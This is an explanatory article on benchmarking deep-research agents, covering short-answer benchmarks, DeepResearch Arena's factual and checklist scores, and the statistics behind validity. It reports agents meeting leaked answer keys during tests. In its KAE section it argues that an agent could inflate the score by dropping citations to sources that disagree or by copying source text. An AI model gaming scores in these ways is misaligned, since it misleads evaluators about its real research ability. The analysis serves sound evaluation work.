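# How to measure the research ability of deep-research agents: factual checks, graded quality and the case for using both

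## Deep-research agents and the abilities they are tested for

A deep-research agent is an AI system that takes an open question, plans a search, reads many sources and writes a long report with citations. OpenAI launched one in February 2025. According to the launch post, *Introducing deep research* (2025), OpenAI trained the model on hard browsing and reasoning tasks using reinforcement learning, which rewards successful attempts. Through this training, the model learned to plan multi-step searches and to backtrack when new information called for it.

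Competitors now offer similar agents. In April 2026, *Deep Research Max* (Haas and Tadepalli, 2026) announced two new versions of Google's agent, both running on the Gemini 3.1 Pro model. TWiT.tv's *ChatGPT vs. Gemini vs. Claude vs. Perplexity* (2026) compared the research modes of those four chatbots that October. *AI for Auto-Research* (2026), a survey of AI tools for scientific work, also covers Elicit and Alibaba's Tongyi DeepResearch, whose model is open for others to use. People use these systems for tasks ranging from market analysis to home repairs (TWiT.tv's test question was about fitting a heat pump in a Sacramento house). It is harder to tell whether the systems can do what a scientist or historian would recognise as research, and evaluators disagree about how to test this.

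### From question to report

A deep-research agent begins with a plan. According to OpenAI's *Deep research in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT may first ask clarifying questions and then shows a proposed plan, which the user can edit. If a user asks why heat pumps save some households less energy than the installers predicted, the plan might list how installers make their predictions, what field measurements exist, and how households change their habits after the switch.

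Then the agent searches and reads. *Benchmarking and Error Analysis of Deep Search and Deep Research LLM Agents* (Yu, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reduces this stage to three actions, which are searching the web, fetching a page and stopping. A search returns a ranked list of titles, addresses and short snippets, and a fetch returns the text of one page. The agent chooses each action based on the question and everything it has done and seen so far. For example, it might read in a field study that thermostat settings matter, then look for surveys of thermostat use even though they weren't in its plan. The pages it gathers form an evidence pool D, and the report r is a function of the question q and that pool, r = f(q, D). The definition in *ADRA-Bank* (2025), a benchmark for academic research agents, also includes a limit on time and tool calls and the condition that the report's claims be attributable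 to the retrieved evidence.

The agent decides when to stop searching. *Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* (2026) prints the instructions for one such system, which must keep a running memory and a checklist of its plan, and write its answer only when it is confident that it has all the information it needs. That confidence can be misplaced. Yu and colleagues' catalogue of errors includes stopping too early and relying on snippets without opening the page behind them. They classify both as errors in "deep search", their name for the same loop when it is used to find a specific fact, but an agent that writes reports can make the same errors.

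The agent writes the report last, and the main difficulty is reconciling the sources. If one field study finds large savings and another finds almost none, a good report explains why, perhaps by pointing to a different climate or way of measuring. Yu and colleagues describe agents that ignore such conflicts and follow whichever source they found early or saw most prominently. Other agents fill gaps in the evidence with what the model learned in training, or drift away from the user's question as the material accumulates. Readers may not notice these problems because the finished report still has headings and citations.

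Accounts of the process divide it into different stages, but the differences are mostly in labelling. *Deep Research* (2025), an earlier survey, lists planning, question developing, web exploration and report generation, while *AI for Auto-Research* finds systems converging on a loop of planning, retrieving, reading, updating and synthesizing. Google Cloud's *Gemini Deep Research Agent* gives limits of about a million tokens (word fragments) of input and 65,536 tokens of output, so a grader may have to assess a report tens of thousands of words long, drawn from far more material than anyone would want to reread.

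### Three abilities

Wan, Yang and colleagues (2025) drew the tasks in their benchmark, *DeepResearch Arena*, from academic seminars. They want evaluation to cover the whole course of research, from literature synthesis to hypothesis generation and empirical validation. On this view, research competence is the ability to take an open question through all three stages.

Literature synthesis means finding, comparing and combining earlier work to show gaps and disagreements, rather than just summarizing each study in turn. For example, an agent might be asked to collect the field studies of heat-pump savings, explain where they conflict, and identify what none of them measured.

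Hypothesis generation means proposing a testable claim or a method that existing work does not already contain. Here the task might be to offer an untested explanation of the missing savings and name an observation that would count against it. An agent could propose that savings fall short mainly where families start heating rooms they used to leave cold. Wan and colleagues give the sample hypothesis that grounded citations improve factual accuracy. It is short and testable, but judging whether it is new requires checking what others have already published.

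Empirical validation means testing a claim by experiment, simulation or data analysis and interpreting the result correctly. Given meter readings and room temperatures from 500 homes before and after the switch, the agent would have to work out whether newly heated rooms account for the shortfall. An agent that can only search, fetch and stop can design such a test, or report one that someone else ran, but it cannot run one. Some agents have more tools (OpenAI's could already plot graphs with Python when it launched), but a grader who sees only the report still has to work out whether the agent ran a test or only described one.

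### Why there is no answer key

Some questions have one right answer. *RESEARCHRUBRICS* (Sharma, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) cites a benchmark question that asks which material has a certain band gap and dislocation density, and the only accepted answer is gallium nitride. The heat-pump question has no single right answer, and the study of teaching provides a useful account of such questions.

Wan and colleagues based their tasks on a distinction that the education researcher David Jonassen drew in 1997 between well-structured and ill-structured problems. A well-structured problem has clear limits and requires few rules, and everyone who solves it reaches the same solution. An ill-structured problem has several solutions and several ways to reach them, and the solver cannot be sure which concepts and rules apply or which solution is best. An engineer may see the missing savings as an installation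 fault, an economist as a change in household behaviour, and a statistician as a bad estimate of the old boiler's energy use. Each framing makes different studies relevant, so three good reports might share hardly any sources. In *DREAM*, Ben Avraham, Li and colleagues (2026) likewise say that two experts given the same query will write different reports that may be equally good.

Some claims in a report can be checked objectively even when the problem is ill-structured. Nobody may be able to prove which heat-pump report is best, but a report that gives a study's result as 40 per cent when the study found 14 is wrong however the problem is framed. Wan and colleagues therefore go too far when they describe ill-structured problems as having no objective evaluation criteria, which is also a stronger claim than Jonassen's. Much of the dispute over evaluation is about how much of a report such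 checks can cover, and what to do about the rest.

### References, rubrics and model judges

A reference-based check compares a report with fixed material, either a known answer, as with gallium nitride, or the text of a page that the report cites. For a cited page, an evaluator can extract key points, each a single factual statement, and record whether the report supports, contradicts or omits each one.

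A rubric is a list of criteria, often weighted, against which a grader scores the report. In Sharma and colleagues' benchmark, people write all the criteria, and the weights run from −5 to 5. A weight of 4 or 5 marks something an adequate answer must contain, and negative weights penalise faults such as false statements and digressions. Suppose a rubric for the heat-pump report gives a weight of 5 to explaining how the field studies measured savings, 3 to reconciling their results, and 2 to naming a gap. A report that fully meets the first criterion, half meets the second and misses the third scores (5 × 1 + 3 × 0.5 + 2 × 0) / 10 = 0.65. Some evaluators have a model write a new rubric for each task, called an adaptive rubric.

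A model judge, which is a language model used in place of a human grader, now usually applies the check or the rubric. Ben Avraham and colleagues tabulate six evaluation schemes, including their own. People write or help to write some of the criteria in three of the six, but a language model, an agent or an automated workflow applies them in every scheme.

The word "objective" can mislead a newcomer here. Wan and colleagues describe their method as combining objective and subjective dimensions, and the objective part is the comparison with cited pages. "Objective" means that a fixed reference exists, but a model may still decide whether the report matches it. For example, the cited page might give savings of 20 to 40 per cent in well-insulated homes, while the report gives "up to 40 per cent". One judge might call the key point supported, while another might object that the report omitted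 the lower figure and the insulation. Rubrics can also contain items that require almost no subjective judgement, such as whether the report gives the sample size of every study it discusses. The distinction between reference-based checks and rubrics is therefore not the same as the distinction between fact and opinion.

### Judging the scores themselves

Validity is the degree to which a score measures the ability it is supposed to measure. Reliability is the degree to which the score stays the same when the grading is repeated or the grader changes. A program that graded reports by counting their citations would be perfectly reliable, since it would return the same number every time, but nearly worthless as a measure of research. Comparing a report with the pages it cites may be a good measure of citation faithfulness (whether a source says what the report claims it says) but a poor one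 of factual correctness (whether the claim is true), because the source itself may be wrong or out of date. Ben Avraham and colleagues similarly argue that the evaluators in most existing benchmarks lack abilities they would need to assess what they are supposed to assess, such as searching for independent evidence.

Researchers often test a benchmark's validity by comparing its ranking of agents with a ranking by experts. Suppose experts rank four agents A, B, C, D and the benchmark ranks them B, A, C, D. Spearman's rank correlation squares the difference d between each agent's two ranks and adds up the squares, which gives 1 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 2. For n agents the coefficient is 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1)), which here is 1 − 12/60 = 0.8. It ranges from −1 for reversed orders to 1 for identical ones. Kendall's tau, another common coefficient, compares the order of each pair of agents. The two rankings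 agree on five of the six pairs and disagree on one, so tau is (5 − 1)/6, or about 0.67. With only four agents, a single swap changes either coefficient considerably. Both coefficients also ignore the size of the gaps between agents, so a benchmark that separates the best agent from the worst by one point can correlate perfectly with experts who see a large difference between them.

The usual measure of agreement on single verdicts is Cohen's kappa, which corrects for the agreement expected by chance. Suppose an expert and a model judge each grade the same 100 rubric criteria. Both mark 85 as met, both mark 5 as unmet, and they split on the remaining 10, five each way. They agree on 90 per cent of the criteria. But each marked 90 criteria as met, and two graders who assigned that many at random would agree about 82 per cent of the time (0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82). Kappa divides the agreement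 above chance by the maximum possible above chance: (0.90 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or about 0.44. Kappa is the better guide here because the judge caught only five of the ten failures the expert found.

Kappa measures reliability when the two graders have equal standing. When one is an expert whose verdict serves as the standard, kappa is also evidence about validity, as is rank correlation with experts. This evidence is only as good as the experts' own grading, because if they reward fluent prose, a judge that does the same will agree with them closely.

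### Four positions

Some evaluators prefer questions with known answers, because the scores are easy to verify and an agent that cannot find a well-hidden fact is unlikely to be able to review a body of literature. Others object that finding facts is only part of research.

Wan and colleagues take that objection seriously and argue for hybrid evaluation, which uses reference-based checks for facts and rubric scoring for quality. In their version, a model writes the rubric. Sharma and colleagues think this is a flaw in such methods because automatic rubrics can miss what matters in a particular field. They want human experts to write the criteria, even if a model applies them.

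The remaining position is that, at least when testing empirical validation, the agent should run the experiment or analyse the data and be graded on that work rather than on a report.

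## The case for questions with known answers

The simplest test for a deep-research agent is a question whose answer is hard to find but easy to check. An agent might need an hour to find out how many homes took part in an obscure heat-pump trial, but a grader can compare its number with the right one in a second. In *GAIA*, Mialon, Fourrier and colleagues (2023) liken such tasks to proof of work, a scheme in which a computer must solve a laborious problem whose solution anyone can verify quickly.

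Part of the argument for questions with known answers is that other ways of grading get worse as AI gets better. People struggle to grade long or highly specialised output, and a model judge may be unable to assess a system more capable than itself. Short answers take almost no effort to grade, and two graders will nearly always agree.

Good prose also earns no credit on questions with known answers. When graders reward it, a high score can hide a lot of error. *ASTRA* (2026) describes an agent that writes reports on IT support tickets. The agent's presentation scores were so near the maximum that its overall score stayed high even when accuracy was modest.

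*Learning Query-Specific Rubrics from Human Preferences for DeepResearch Report Generation* points out that developers can also use questions with verifiable answers to train agents, because a program can automatically reward correct answers.

### Three benchmarks

GAIA has 466 questions that people find tedious rather than difficult. One asks for the enrolment of a clinical trial on acne patients, as listed on the US National Institutes of Health website (the answer is 90). A harder one starts from a NASA photograph of two astronauts. The agent must identify the smaller figure, find the astronaut group that person belonged to, and work out which member of the group spent the least time in space and how many minutes that was.

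Annotators wrote the questions from sources that were unlikely to disappear, such as Wikipedia, and often named the source in the question. Two more annotators then answered each question independently. The team kept the question if all three agreed, and otherwise repaired or removed it. Only 68 per cent passed unchanged, and each question took about two hours of annotators' time, so the method saves effort only in grading. The agent must end with a number, a few words or a list, and a program compares this with the reference answer after allowing for differences of format.

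*Humanity's Last Exam* (Phan, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) is meant to test the limit of expert knowledge. Nearly 1,000 contributors supplied questions, and the public set has 2,500 in more than a hundred subjects. One question is how many paired tendons a particular small bone in a hummingbird supports. Contributors first tried their questions on leading models, and only those that the models failed went forward. More than 70,000 attempts produced about 13,000 such questions, which experts then reviewed in two rounds. Roughly a quarter of the final questions are multiple-choice, and the rest have a short exact answer. A model, o3-mini, grades the answers, because a program looking for identical text might reject a fraction when the key has the equivalent decimal. Phan and colleagues prohibited open-ended questions, so Wan and colleagues are wrong to describe the exam as a collection of open-ended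 research questions.

BrowseComp, which Wei and colleagues introduced in 2025, focuses on search. According to *FALCA* (2026), a paper on training search agents, BrowseComp's 1,266 questions have short answers that an agent can rarely find by searching for the words of the question. The agent has to combine clues from several pages and rule out candidates that fit only some of them. A question in this style might ask for a heat-pump trial that ran in a coastal town, lost a fifth of its households, and had a lead author who had earlier published on insulation. Many trials will meet two of these conditions, so finding the right one may take dozens of searches, although checking a proposed answer is easy. Here too, a model usually compares the answer with the key. The *Yunque DeepResearch Technical Report* (2026), for example, used GPT-4o as the judge for both BrowseComp and Humanity's Last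 Exam.

### Grading the search itself

An evaluator who knows which documents are relevant to a question can score the search separately. Suppose a collection contains 12 relevant field studies of heat pumps. Agent A fetches 20 documents, including 9 of the 12. Its precision, the share of fetched documents that are relevant, is 9/20 = 0.45. Its recall, the share of relevant documents that it fetched, is 9/12 = 0.75. Agent B fetches only 5 documents, all of them relevant, so its precision is 1 and its recall is 5/12, or about 0.42.

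Evaluators often combine precision (P) and recall (R) into the F1 score, 2PR / (P + R). Agent B scores slightly higher than agent A, 0.59 to 0.56, even though B missed seven of the twelve studies. Most researchers would rather have A for a literature review, because one missed study can change the conclusion.

Measuring recall requires a complete list of relevant documents. An evaluator can compile one for a fixed collection, but nobody has one for the open web. Neither measure shows whether the agent understood what it fetched.

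### Scores in late 2026

When Mialon and colleagues published GAIA, people answered 92 per cent of the questions correctly and GPT-4 with plugins 15 per cent. In the *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (2025), the best result on the 165 public validation questions was 64.8 per cent. By May 2026, Wizwand's *Agentic Search on GAIA text* showed a top score of 80.3 per cent on a text-only subset, achieved by a fairly small model with 30 billion parameters. The three AI scores come from different sets of questions, so they give only a rough idea of progress. GAIA no longer appears among the results in *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch post of September 2026.

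Humanity's Last Exam has stayed difficult for longer. Phan and colleagues found that the first models they tested scored between 2.7 and 13.4 per cent, and thought it plausible that models would pass 50 per cent by the end of 2025. Fortune (2025) quoted a forecast that the exam might be saturated within 12 months. Both predictions were too early. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* (2026) reported a record of 48.4 per cent in mid-February 2026, compared with about 90 per cent for human experts in their own fields. The highest score in OpenAI's September table is 65.0 per cent, for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 with tools.

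BrowseComp scores are close to the ceiling. In the same table, GPT-6 Astra scores 91.5 per cent, Claude Opus 5 90.8 and GPT-5.6 Sol 90.4. With 1,266 questions, a score near 91 per cent has a sampling margin of about ±1.6 points (1.96 × √(0.91 × 0.09 / 1266) = 0.016), so these scores are too close to rank the three models reliably. The set-up can affect the score more than the model does. R&D World (2026) lists Claude Mythos 5 at 88.0 per cent when it works alone and 93.3 per cent when several agents share the work. OpenRouter (2026), a service that gives access to many models, also compares results for the same model with different search providers and search budgets.

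OpenAI's table gives scores for three models on both BrowseComp and Humanity's Last Exam, and the two benchmarks rank them in opposite orders. GPT-6 Astra leads on BrowseComp, followed by Opus 5 and then Fable 5. On the exam, Fable 5 scores 63.8 per cent, Opus 5 63.6 and Astra 57.2. Some of these gaps are tiny, but the reversal is a reason not to treat success on short questions as a single ability.

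Such scores are also not fully repeatable. GAIA's program always gives the same verdict on the same answer, but an agent may not give the same answer twice. *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025) notes that agents on GAIA read live web pages and take many steps, so they may get a question right in one run and wrong in the next. Scores can also depend on how evaluators count refusals. Claude Fable 5 refused 9 per cent of the questions on Humanity's Last Exam, according to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, and its standing across several benchmarks fell sharply when evaluators counted refusals as failures.

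### Finding the answer key

Saturation leaves a benchmark unable to separate the best agents, but leakage is worse because it can make a score misleading. Any model may have seen test answers during training, but an agent with web access can also find them during the test. *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three degrees of this: the agent's search returns addresses that point to the benchmark, the agent opens a page containing the question or its source, or it opens a page containing both the question and the answer.

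They ran most of their tests on Tongyi DeepResearch with six sets of medical questions. On MedMCQA, an older set, web access raised the agent's score from 72.5 to 87.3 per cent, but it came across leaked answers to nearly a quarter of the questions. It got 97.5 per cent of those questions right, so it is hard to say how much of the improvement came from research. Gemini Deep Research had the same problem, visiting pages with both question and answer for 60 of 100 sampled questions from another set, MedQA.

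Wang and colleagues estimate that leakage inflates scores by up to 4 percentage points, with the largest effect on questions from Humanity's Last Exam. This estimate is less reliable than the examples. Tongyi DeepResearch scored 24.8 per cent on all 149 of the exam questions they used, and 20.8 per cent on those for which its searches returned no suspicious addresses. The gap measures inflation only if the two sets of questions are equally hard, and they may not be. On MedQA the agent did worse on the questions for which suspicious addresses appeared (88.0 per cent against 92.8), perhaps because harder questions make it search more. The agent also found the answer outright for only three of the 149 exam questions.

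Precision and recall are also useful here. Wang and colleagues used a model to look for leaked answers and compared its results with human checks. On one set its precision was 100 per cent and its recall 83.3 per cent, so every leak it flagged was real but it missed about one in six. On MedQA they could give only the precision, 94.85 per cent, because people had checked only the cases the model flagged.

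Evaluators have some defences against leaked answers. Mialon and colleagues withheld the answers to 300 GAIA questions, and Phan and colleagues kept some questions private. Wang and colleagues recommend closed test environments and published search logs. A web page also titled *Humanity's Last Exam* describes how Claude Mythos Preview took the exam with known sources of answers blocked. Another model then read the transcripts, and any answer that had come from a leak counted as wrong. None of this stops developers from training for the kind of question a benchmark contains, a practice the University of Sydney (2026) compares to cramming for an exam.

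### What a correct answer leaves out

Suppose the question is how many homes a heat-pump trial included in its final analysis, and the answer is 47. A careful agent finds the trial's report, sees that 58 homes enrolled and 11 dropped out, and confirms the total in the results. An agent would also get full marks if it took the number from a search snippet about a different trial that happened to have 47 homes, and never opened the page.

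Supporters of short answers can reply that luck averages out. If the careful method is right 90 per cent of the time and the guesswork 30 per cent, one correct answer is three times as likely to come from the careful agent, but three in a row are 27 times as likely. Over hundreds of questions the two agents will be far apart. Luck returns if evaluators allow several attempts, though. *JoyAgent-JDGenie* (2025) defines a score called Pass@N as the probability that at least one of N runs succeeds, and over five runs the lucky agent would succeed with a probability of 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83 per cent. (Its own results are mostly for single runs.)

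Averaging does not correct for a shortcut that works repeatedly, such as finding leaked answers. If a model answered a question correctly through faulty reasoning, Phan and colleagues encouraged contributors to change the question, for instance by adding options. Mialon and colleagues acknowledge that GAIA does not grade how a model reaches its answer, because several methods may be sound and there is no simple way to grade them.

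These benchmarks also exclude much of what makes research difficult. To guarantee a single right answer, Mialon and colleagues repaired or removed every GAIA question on which their annotators disagreed. That is sensible for a test of fact-finding, but it means an agent never has to decide between two contradictory field studies. The team concedes that a real user would ask a vaguer question, and that a useful assistant would then have to cite its sources or choose the most trustworthy one.

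Choosing a question is also part of research, but in these tests the evaluator has already chosen it. Originality is even harder to test, because somebody must know the answer beforehand. Humanity's Last Exam accepts questions based on unpublished research, but the contributor still has the solution. Mathematics is a partial exception, because a computer can check a formal proof without an answer key. One example is the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem that the models in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) formalised in 30 hours. Wan and colleagues object to such omissions, arguing that accuracy scores miss the reasoning, creativity and rigour of real research.

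### Do short-answer scores predict good reports?

These omissions would matter less if agents that did well on short questions also wrote the best reports. Researchers could test this directly by giving many agents both kinds of task on the same subjects and correlating the scores. No such study seems to exist, and the indirect evidence is mixed.

*LifeSearch* (2026) graded long reports by 12 systems on practical tasks. The systems that searched and read more tended to score higher, with a Spearman correlation of 0.76. GPT-5.6 Sol averaged 86 rounds of interaction per task and scored 63.4 per cent, while GLM-5.2 averaged 11 and scored 37.1 per cent. This suggests that the persistence BrowseComp tests for also helps agents write reports. But the facts an agent found counted only if it included them in the report, and systems that search more may also be better at writing.

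In *RubricAtlas* (2026) the relationship is much weaker. Among agents working on the same task, report scores correlated with searches and page reads at between 0.16 and 0.26, depending on the judge and the measure. Part of the difference may arise because *LifeSearch* compared averages for whole systems, which smooths out the variation between individual reports. Scores in *RubricAtlas* were also much more strongly associated with report length than with page reads.

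Across the 987 ticket reports in *ASTRA*, accuracy had a correlation of 0.32 with completeness, 0.22 with clarity and 0.15 with technical depth. Even the highest of these means that accuracy and completeness share only about a tenth of their variation (0.32² ≈ 0.10). The correlations may be low partly because the presentation scores were nearly all high and so could vary little. IT tickets are also very different from literature reviews. Still, these results do not justify using a BrowseComp score instead of reading the reports.

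### A narrow score with a clear meaning

Phan and colleagues write that high accuracy on their exam "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities", because it tests structured academic problems. A developer who advertises an exam score as proof of research ability is therefore misusing the exam. Still, a narrow score with a clear meaning may well be more useful than a broad one that nobody knows how to interpret.

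Supporters can also argue that research depends on finding facts. An agent that cannot find the field studies of heat pumps cannot reconcile them. This argument fits BrowseComp better than Humanity's Last Exam, because BrowseComp tests search, while Humanity's Last Exam tests specialist knowledge, such as the anatomy of hummingbird tendons, that a good historian doesn't need. It also implies that a low BrowseComp score is more informative than a high one. A low score is a good reason to distrust an agent's literature reviews, unless a poor search tool or a run of refusals explains it. A high score removes that doubt but leaves open whether the agent can use what it finds. With several models now above 90 per cent, BrowseComp is most useful for screening weaker agents and for checking that a change to a strong one hasn't damaged its search.

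## The case for two scores: how DeepResearch Arena grades a report

A high BrowseComp score doesn't show whether an agent can make good use of the pages it finds. Wan and colleagues designed DeepResearch Arena to test this by giving agents research tasks and grading their reports. Their case for the benchmark concerns both where tasks should come from and how to grade the reports.

Wan and colleagues argue that earlier benchmarks either draw their tasks from papers and web pages, which models may have read during training, or depend on experts to write every question, which keeps the sets small. Either way, the agent receives a question cut off from the discussion that produced it. They quote Einstein's remark that formulating a problem is often more essential than solving it, and they think academic seminars capture that step because researchers there raise open questions and explore ideas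 they are unsure about. They add that seminar recordings rarely end up in training data.

Wan and colleagues argue that every existing grading method has a serious weakness. Accuracy scores miss reasoning and method. Human graders are expensive and often disagree. Model judges, especially small ones, can misread complicated tasks. Rubrics need either a reference answer, which an open-ended task does not have, or an expert to write criteria for each task, which is too slow for thousands of tasks. DeepResearch Arena therefore gives each report a factual score, based on the pages it cites, and a quality score, based on a checklist that a model writes for the task. An agent can do well on one and badly on the other, and a single score would hide the difference. GPT-4.1 is the clearest example. In English it contradicted its sources less often than any other system they tested, but it got a low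 quality score.

### From seminar to task

The pipeline starts with videos of more than 200 seminars in 12 disciplines, most of them about an hour or longer. Speech recognition turns each video into a transcript. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 then extracts short research leads, which Wan and colleagues call inspirations. Each lead must meet at least two of four criteria: it is new, it gives a clear starting point for further work, it exposes an unresolved difficulty, and data could confirm or refute it. The model looks for cue phrases such as "unsolved" or "we propose" and labels each lead as a limitation, a methodology, a hypothesis or an interdisciplinary idea.

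One sample inspiration comes from a talk on hypergraphs, which are networks where a link can join more than two nodes. Each link has a colour, and the problem is to colour the nodes so that as few links as possible contain a node whose colour differs from the link's. The inspiration is that a simple greedy algorithm makes at most twice as many mistakes as the best colouring and runs in time proportional to the total size of the links.

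Claude Sonnet 4 next turns sets of inspirations into tasks, five to eight at a time. Each task has at most 100 words, asks for a concrete deliverable, and belongs to one of three phases:

- Synthesize: literature surveys, market scans and studies of what users need.
- Design: hypotheses, experimental protocols, system specifications and evaluation metrics.
- Evaluate: experiments or simulations, reviews of bias and replicability, and comparisons.

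Every batch must cover all three phases. A design task from the hypergraph talk is to write a protocol for comparing the greedy algorithm with other fast methods, including datasets, performance measures and significance tests. Agents answer every task in writing, so even a task that calls for an experiment is graded as text.

This process produced more than 10,000 tasks, or about 50 per seminar, so the collection is less varied than its size suggests. To choose the best tasks, Wan and colleagues use the Elo system, which chess federations use to rate players. Every task starts at 1200. GPT-4o mini compares random pairs, picks the better task in each, and gives its confidence C, from 0.5 to 1. If tasks a and b have ratings r_a and r_b, the expected score of a is

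e_a = 1 / (1 + 10^((r_b − r_a)/400)).

If task a wins, its rating changes by 32 × (C − e_a), where C is the confidence in the win and e_a is a's expected score. Two new tasks both start at 1200 and each have an expected score of 0.5, so a win with confidence 0.8 raises the winner to 1200 + 32 × (0.8 − 0.5) = 1209.6 and lowers the loser to 1190.4.

A chess rating settles over many games, but Wan and colleagues give an example with only two rounds of comparisons. After two rounds, at least a quarter of the tasks, or about 2,500, would normally have won both times, and no rating could be above 1232. Which of these tasks make the top 100 depends heavily on the confidence figures GPT-4o mini happened to give and on which opponents each task drew. To keep costs down, Wan and colleagues tested the agents on only these 100 tasks.

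The selection also fits awkwardly with the theory behind the benchmark. GPT-4o mini is instructed to favour tasks with unambiguous wording and a concrete deliverable. Those criteria are sensible for a test, but an ill-structured problem has no single right formulation, and here a model has already chosen one. The hypergraph task even lists what the protocol should contain. The agent therefore skips most of the problem formulation that Einstein's remark was about, except in tasks that ask it to propose a hypothesis.

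### What the leakage test can detect

Wan and colleagues also checked whether models had memorised the tasks. They cut each of 100 tasks at the punctuation mark nearest its middle, gave the first half to each of the eight models in their study, and compared what the model wrote next with the real second half. Their similarity score has three parts:

similarity = 0.4 × character overlap + 0.4 × word-frequency similarity + 0.2 × share of the real words recovered.

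DeepResearch Arena counted any score above 0.7 as a possible leak. None of the 800 continuations reached that level, and their average score was 0.126. In the paper's example, the first half of the task asks for a test of tools that help software architects understand AI systems. The model's continuation scored 0.4 × 0.153 + 0.4 × 0.094 + 0.2 × 0.143 = 0.127.

This is weak evidence even about the wording. In the printed example the model began to carry out the task instead of completing the sentence, as chat models tend to do, so it might not have recited the second half even if it had memorised it. The formula also penalises long outputs. Suppose a model recites a 300-character ending perfectly but keeps writing, for 2,000 characters in total. Character overlap is twice the length of the shared sequence divided by the combined length of the two texts, or 600/2,300 = 0.26. The word-frequency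 similarity would then have to be about 0.99 for the total to reach 0.7, and the extra text would pull it well below that. Also, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote the tasks in 2025, so most of the models had probably finished training before the wording existed.

A newly worded task can also cover a subject that is already in the literature. *Growing a Random Maximal Independent Set Produces a 2-approximate Vertex Cover* (Veldt, 2022) proved the hypergraph result for links of equal weight about three years before the benchmark appeared. *Optimal LP Rounding and Linear-Time Approximation Algorithms for Clustering Edge-Colored Hypergraphs* (Veldt, 2022) describes other linear-time algorithms with the same guarantee. Both papers may well be in models' training data, and an agent can find them with a search.

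That does not spoil the task, since a good literature review should find both papers. But the leakage test shows at most that the models had not memorised the wording of the tasks. The material could still have been familiar to them, and people who ask whether an agent can do research usually want to know whether it was.

### Key points from the agent's own sources

The factual score is called Keypoint-Aligned Evaluation (KAE). A program fetches every page the report cites. Gemini 2.5 Flash, a fast Google model, extracts the key points on each page that are crucial to answering the question, and must copy the supporting passages word for word. After removing duplicates, the evaluator has a single set of key points, K. The same model then reads the task, the report and one key point at a time, and decides whether the report supports, contradicts or omits it. This gives three rates:

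- Supported rate = number of key points supported / |K|
- Contradicted rate = number of key points contradicted / |K|
- Omitted rate = number of key points omitted / |K|

Here |K| is the number of key points in the set. Wan and colleagues want the supported rate to be high and the other two low.

Suppose an agent writes about heat-pump savings and cites two field studies, A and B. Study A yields seven key points, and the report supports them all. Study B yields three, of which the report contradicts one and omits two. The supported rate is therefore 70 per cent, with 10 per cent contradicted and 20 per cent omitted. If the agent deletes the citation to B and changes nothing else, K shrinks to the seven key points from A and the supported rate rises to 100 per cent. The research is no better, and readers no longer have a reference to a study that disagrees with the report.

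This happens because the reference comes from the agent's own citations. This can also penalise careful synthesis. If studies A and B report conflicting savings, and a report cites both, both findings go into K. If the report then explains why A is more reliable, it may contradict a key point from B. A report that never cites B avoids this risk because B's findings aren't in K. An agent trained to maximise this score would learn to cite only sources that agree with each other, even though examining disagreement between sources is much of the purpose of a literature review.

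Copying from sources would also raise a report's KAE score. *DRBench* (2025), a benchmark for research in companies, checks reports against a fixed list of insights. In its early experiments, several agents found nearly all the insights by extracting entire documents, so the benchmark capped the number an agent could submit at five more than the list contained. KAE has no such cap, so a report that pasted in its sources could score close to 100 per cent.

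KAE's formulas measure how much of the sources' content appears in the report, which is narrower than the factual correctness and grounding that Wan and colleagues say KAE measures. They don't measure whether the sources support each of the report's claims, as a check of citation faithfulness would. If an agent invents a statistic that none of its cited pages mentions, the statistic matches no key point, so all three rates stay the same. An agent can also gain credit for repeating a source's mistake.

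A fixed reference avoids the problem of deleted citations. *DeepResearchGym* (2025) uses nearly the same supported and contradicted rates as KAE, but its questions come from search logs and its key points come from the pages people clicked on. All agents are therefore graded against the same key points, whatever they cite. However, an agent that finds better pages than the users did may get no credit for them. The method also needs a record of relevant pages for every question, while KAE works on a new task straight away. This matters to Wan and colleagues because they want a method that can handle thousands of tasks.

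### A checklist for each task

The quality score, Adaptively-generated Checklist Evaluation (ACE), takes two steps. First, a model reads the task and writes three to six criteria, with weights that add up to about 1. Its instructions specify what to emphasise for each type of task, such as testability for a hypothesis and statistical rigour for a simulation. A model then grades the report on one criterion at a time, giving a whole number from 0 to 10, and the ACE score is the weighted average of these grades.

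For the hypergraph task, Gemini 2.5 Flash wrote four criteria:

| Criterion | Weight | Illustrative score | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Methodological rigour and experimental design | 0.45 | 4 | 1.80 |
| Technical accuracy and theoretical grounding | 0.30 | 4 | 1.20 |
| Completeness and feasibility | 0.15 | 5 | 0.75 |
| Clarity and professional documentation | 0.10 | 6 | 0.60 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 4.35 |

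Wan and colleagues publish the total score of 4.35 for one report on this task. The four scores used here to reach it are illustrative, and other combinations would give the same total.

These weights prevent polished writing from hiding a weak method, which was a problem with the IT reports in *ASTRA*. Raising clarity from 6 to a perfect 10 would add only 0.4, while one more point for rigour would add 0.45. The weights look reasonable here, though a model that writes its own weights can choose badly.

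The checklist also covers technical accuracy, which makes up 30 per cent of the hypergraph score. The grading instructions give the judge the task, the criterion and the report, but none of the sources, so it has to assess accuracy from its existing knowledge of approximation algorithms. The factual and quality scores are therefore partly meant to measure the same thing, but they rely on different evidence.

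The judge's instructions are also severe. They include "Assume inadequacy by default" and define scores of 1 to 4 as inadequate and 5 to 7 as basic competence. Wan and colleagues say their results show the benchmark is hard for leading agents. Some of that difficulty comes from the marking scheme, so 4 out of 10 is not comparable to 40 per cent on an exam.

DeepResearch Arena also argues that using one model to write the checklist and another to apply it reduces bias, and suggests using GPT-4o to write it. In the paper's experiments, however, Gemini 2.5 Flash did both jobs. It also extracted and judged the key points, and it was one of the eight systems graded.

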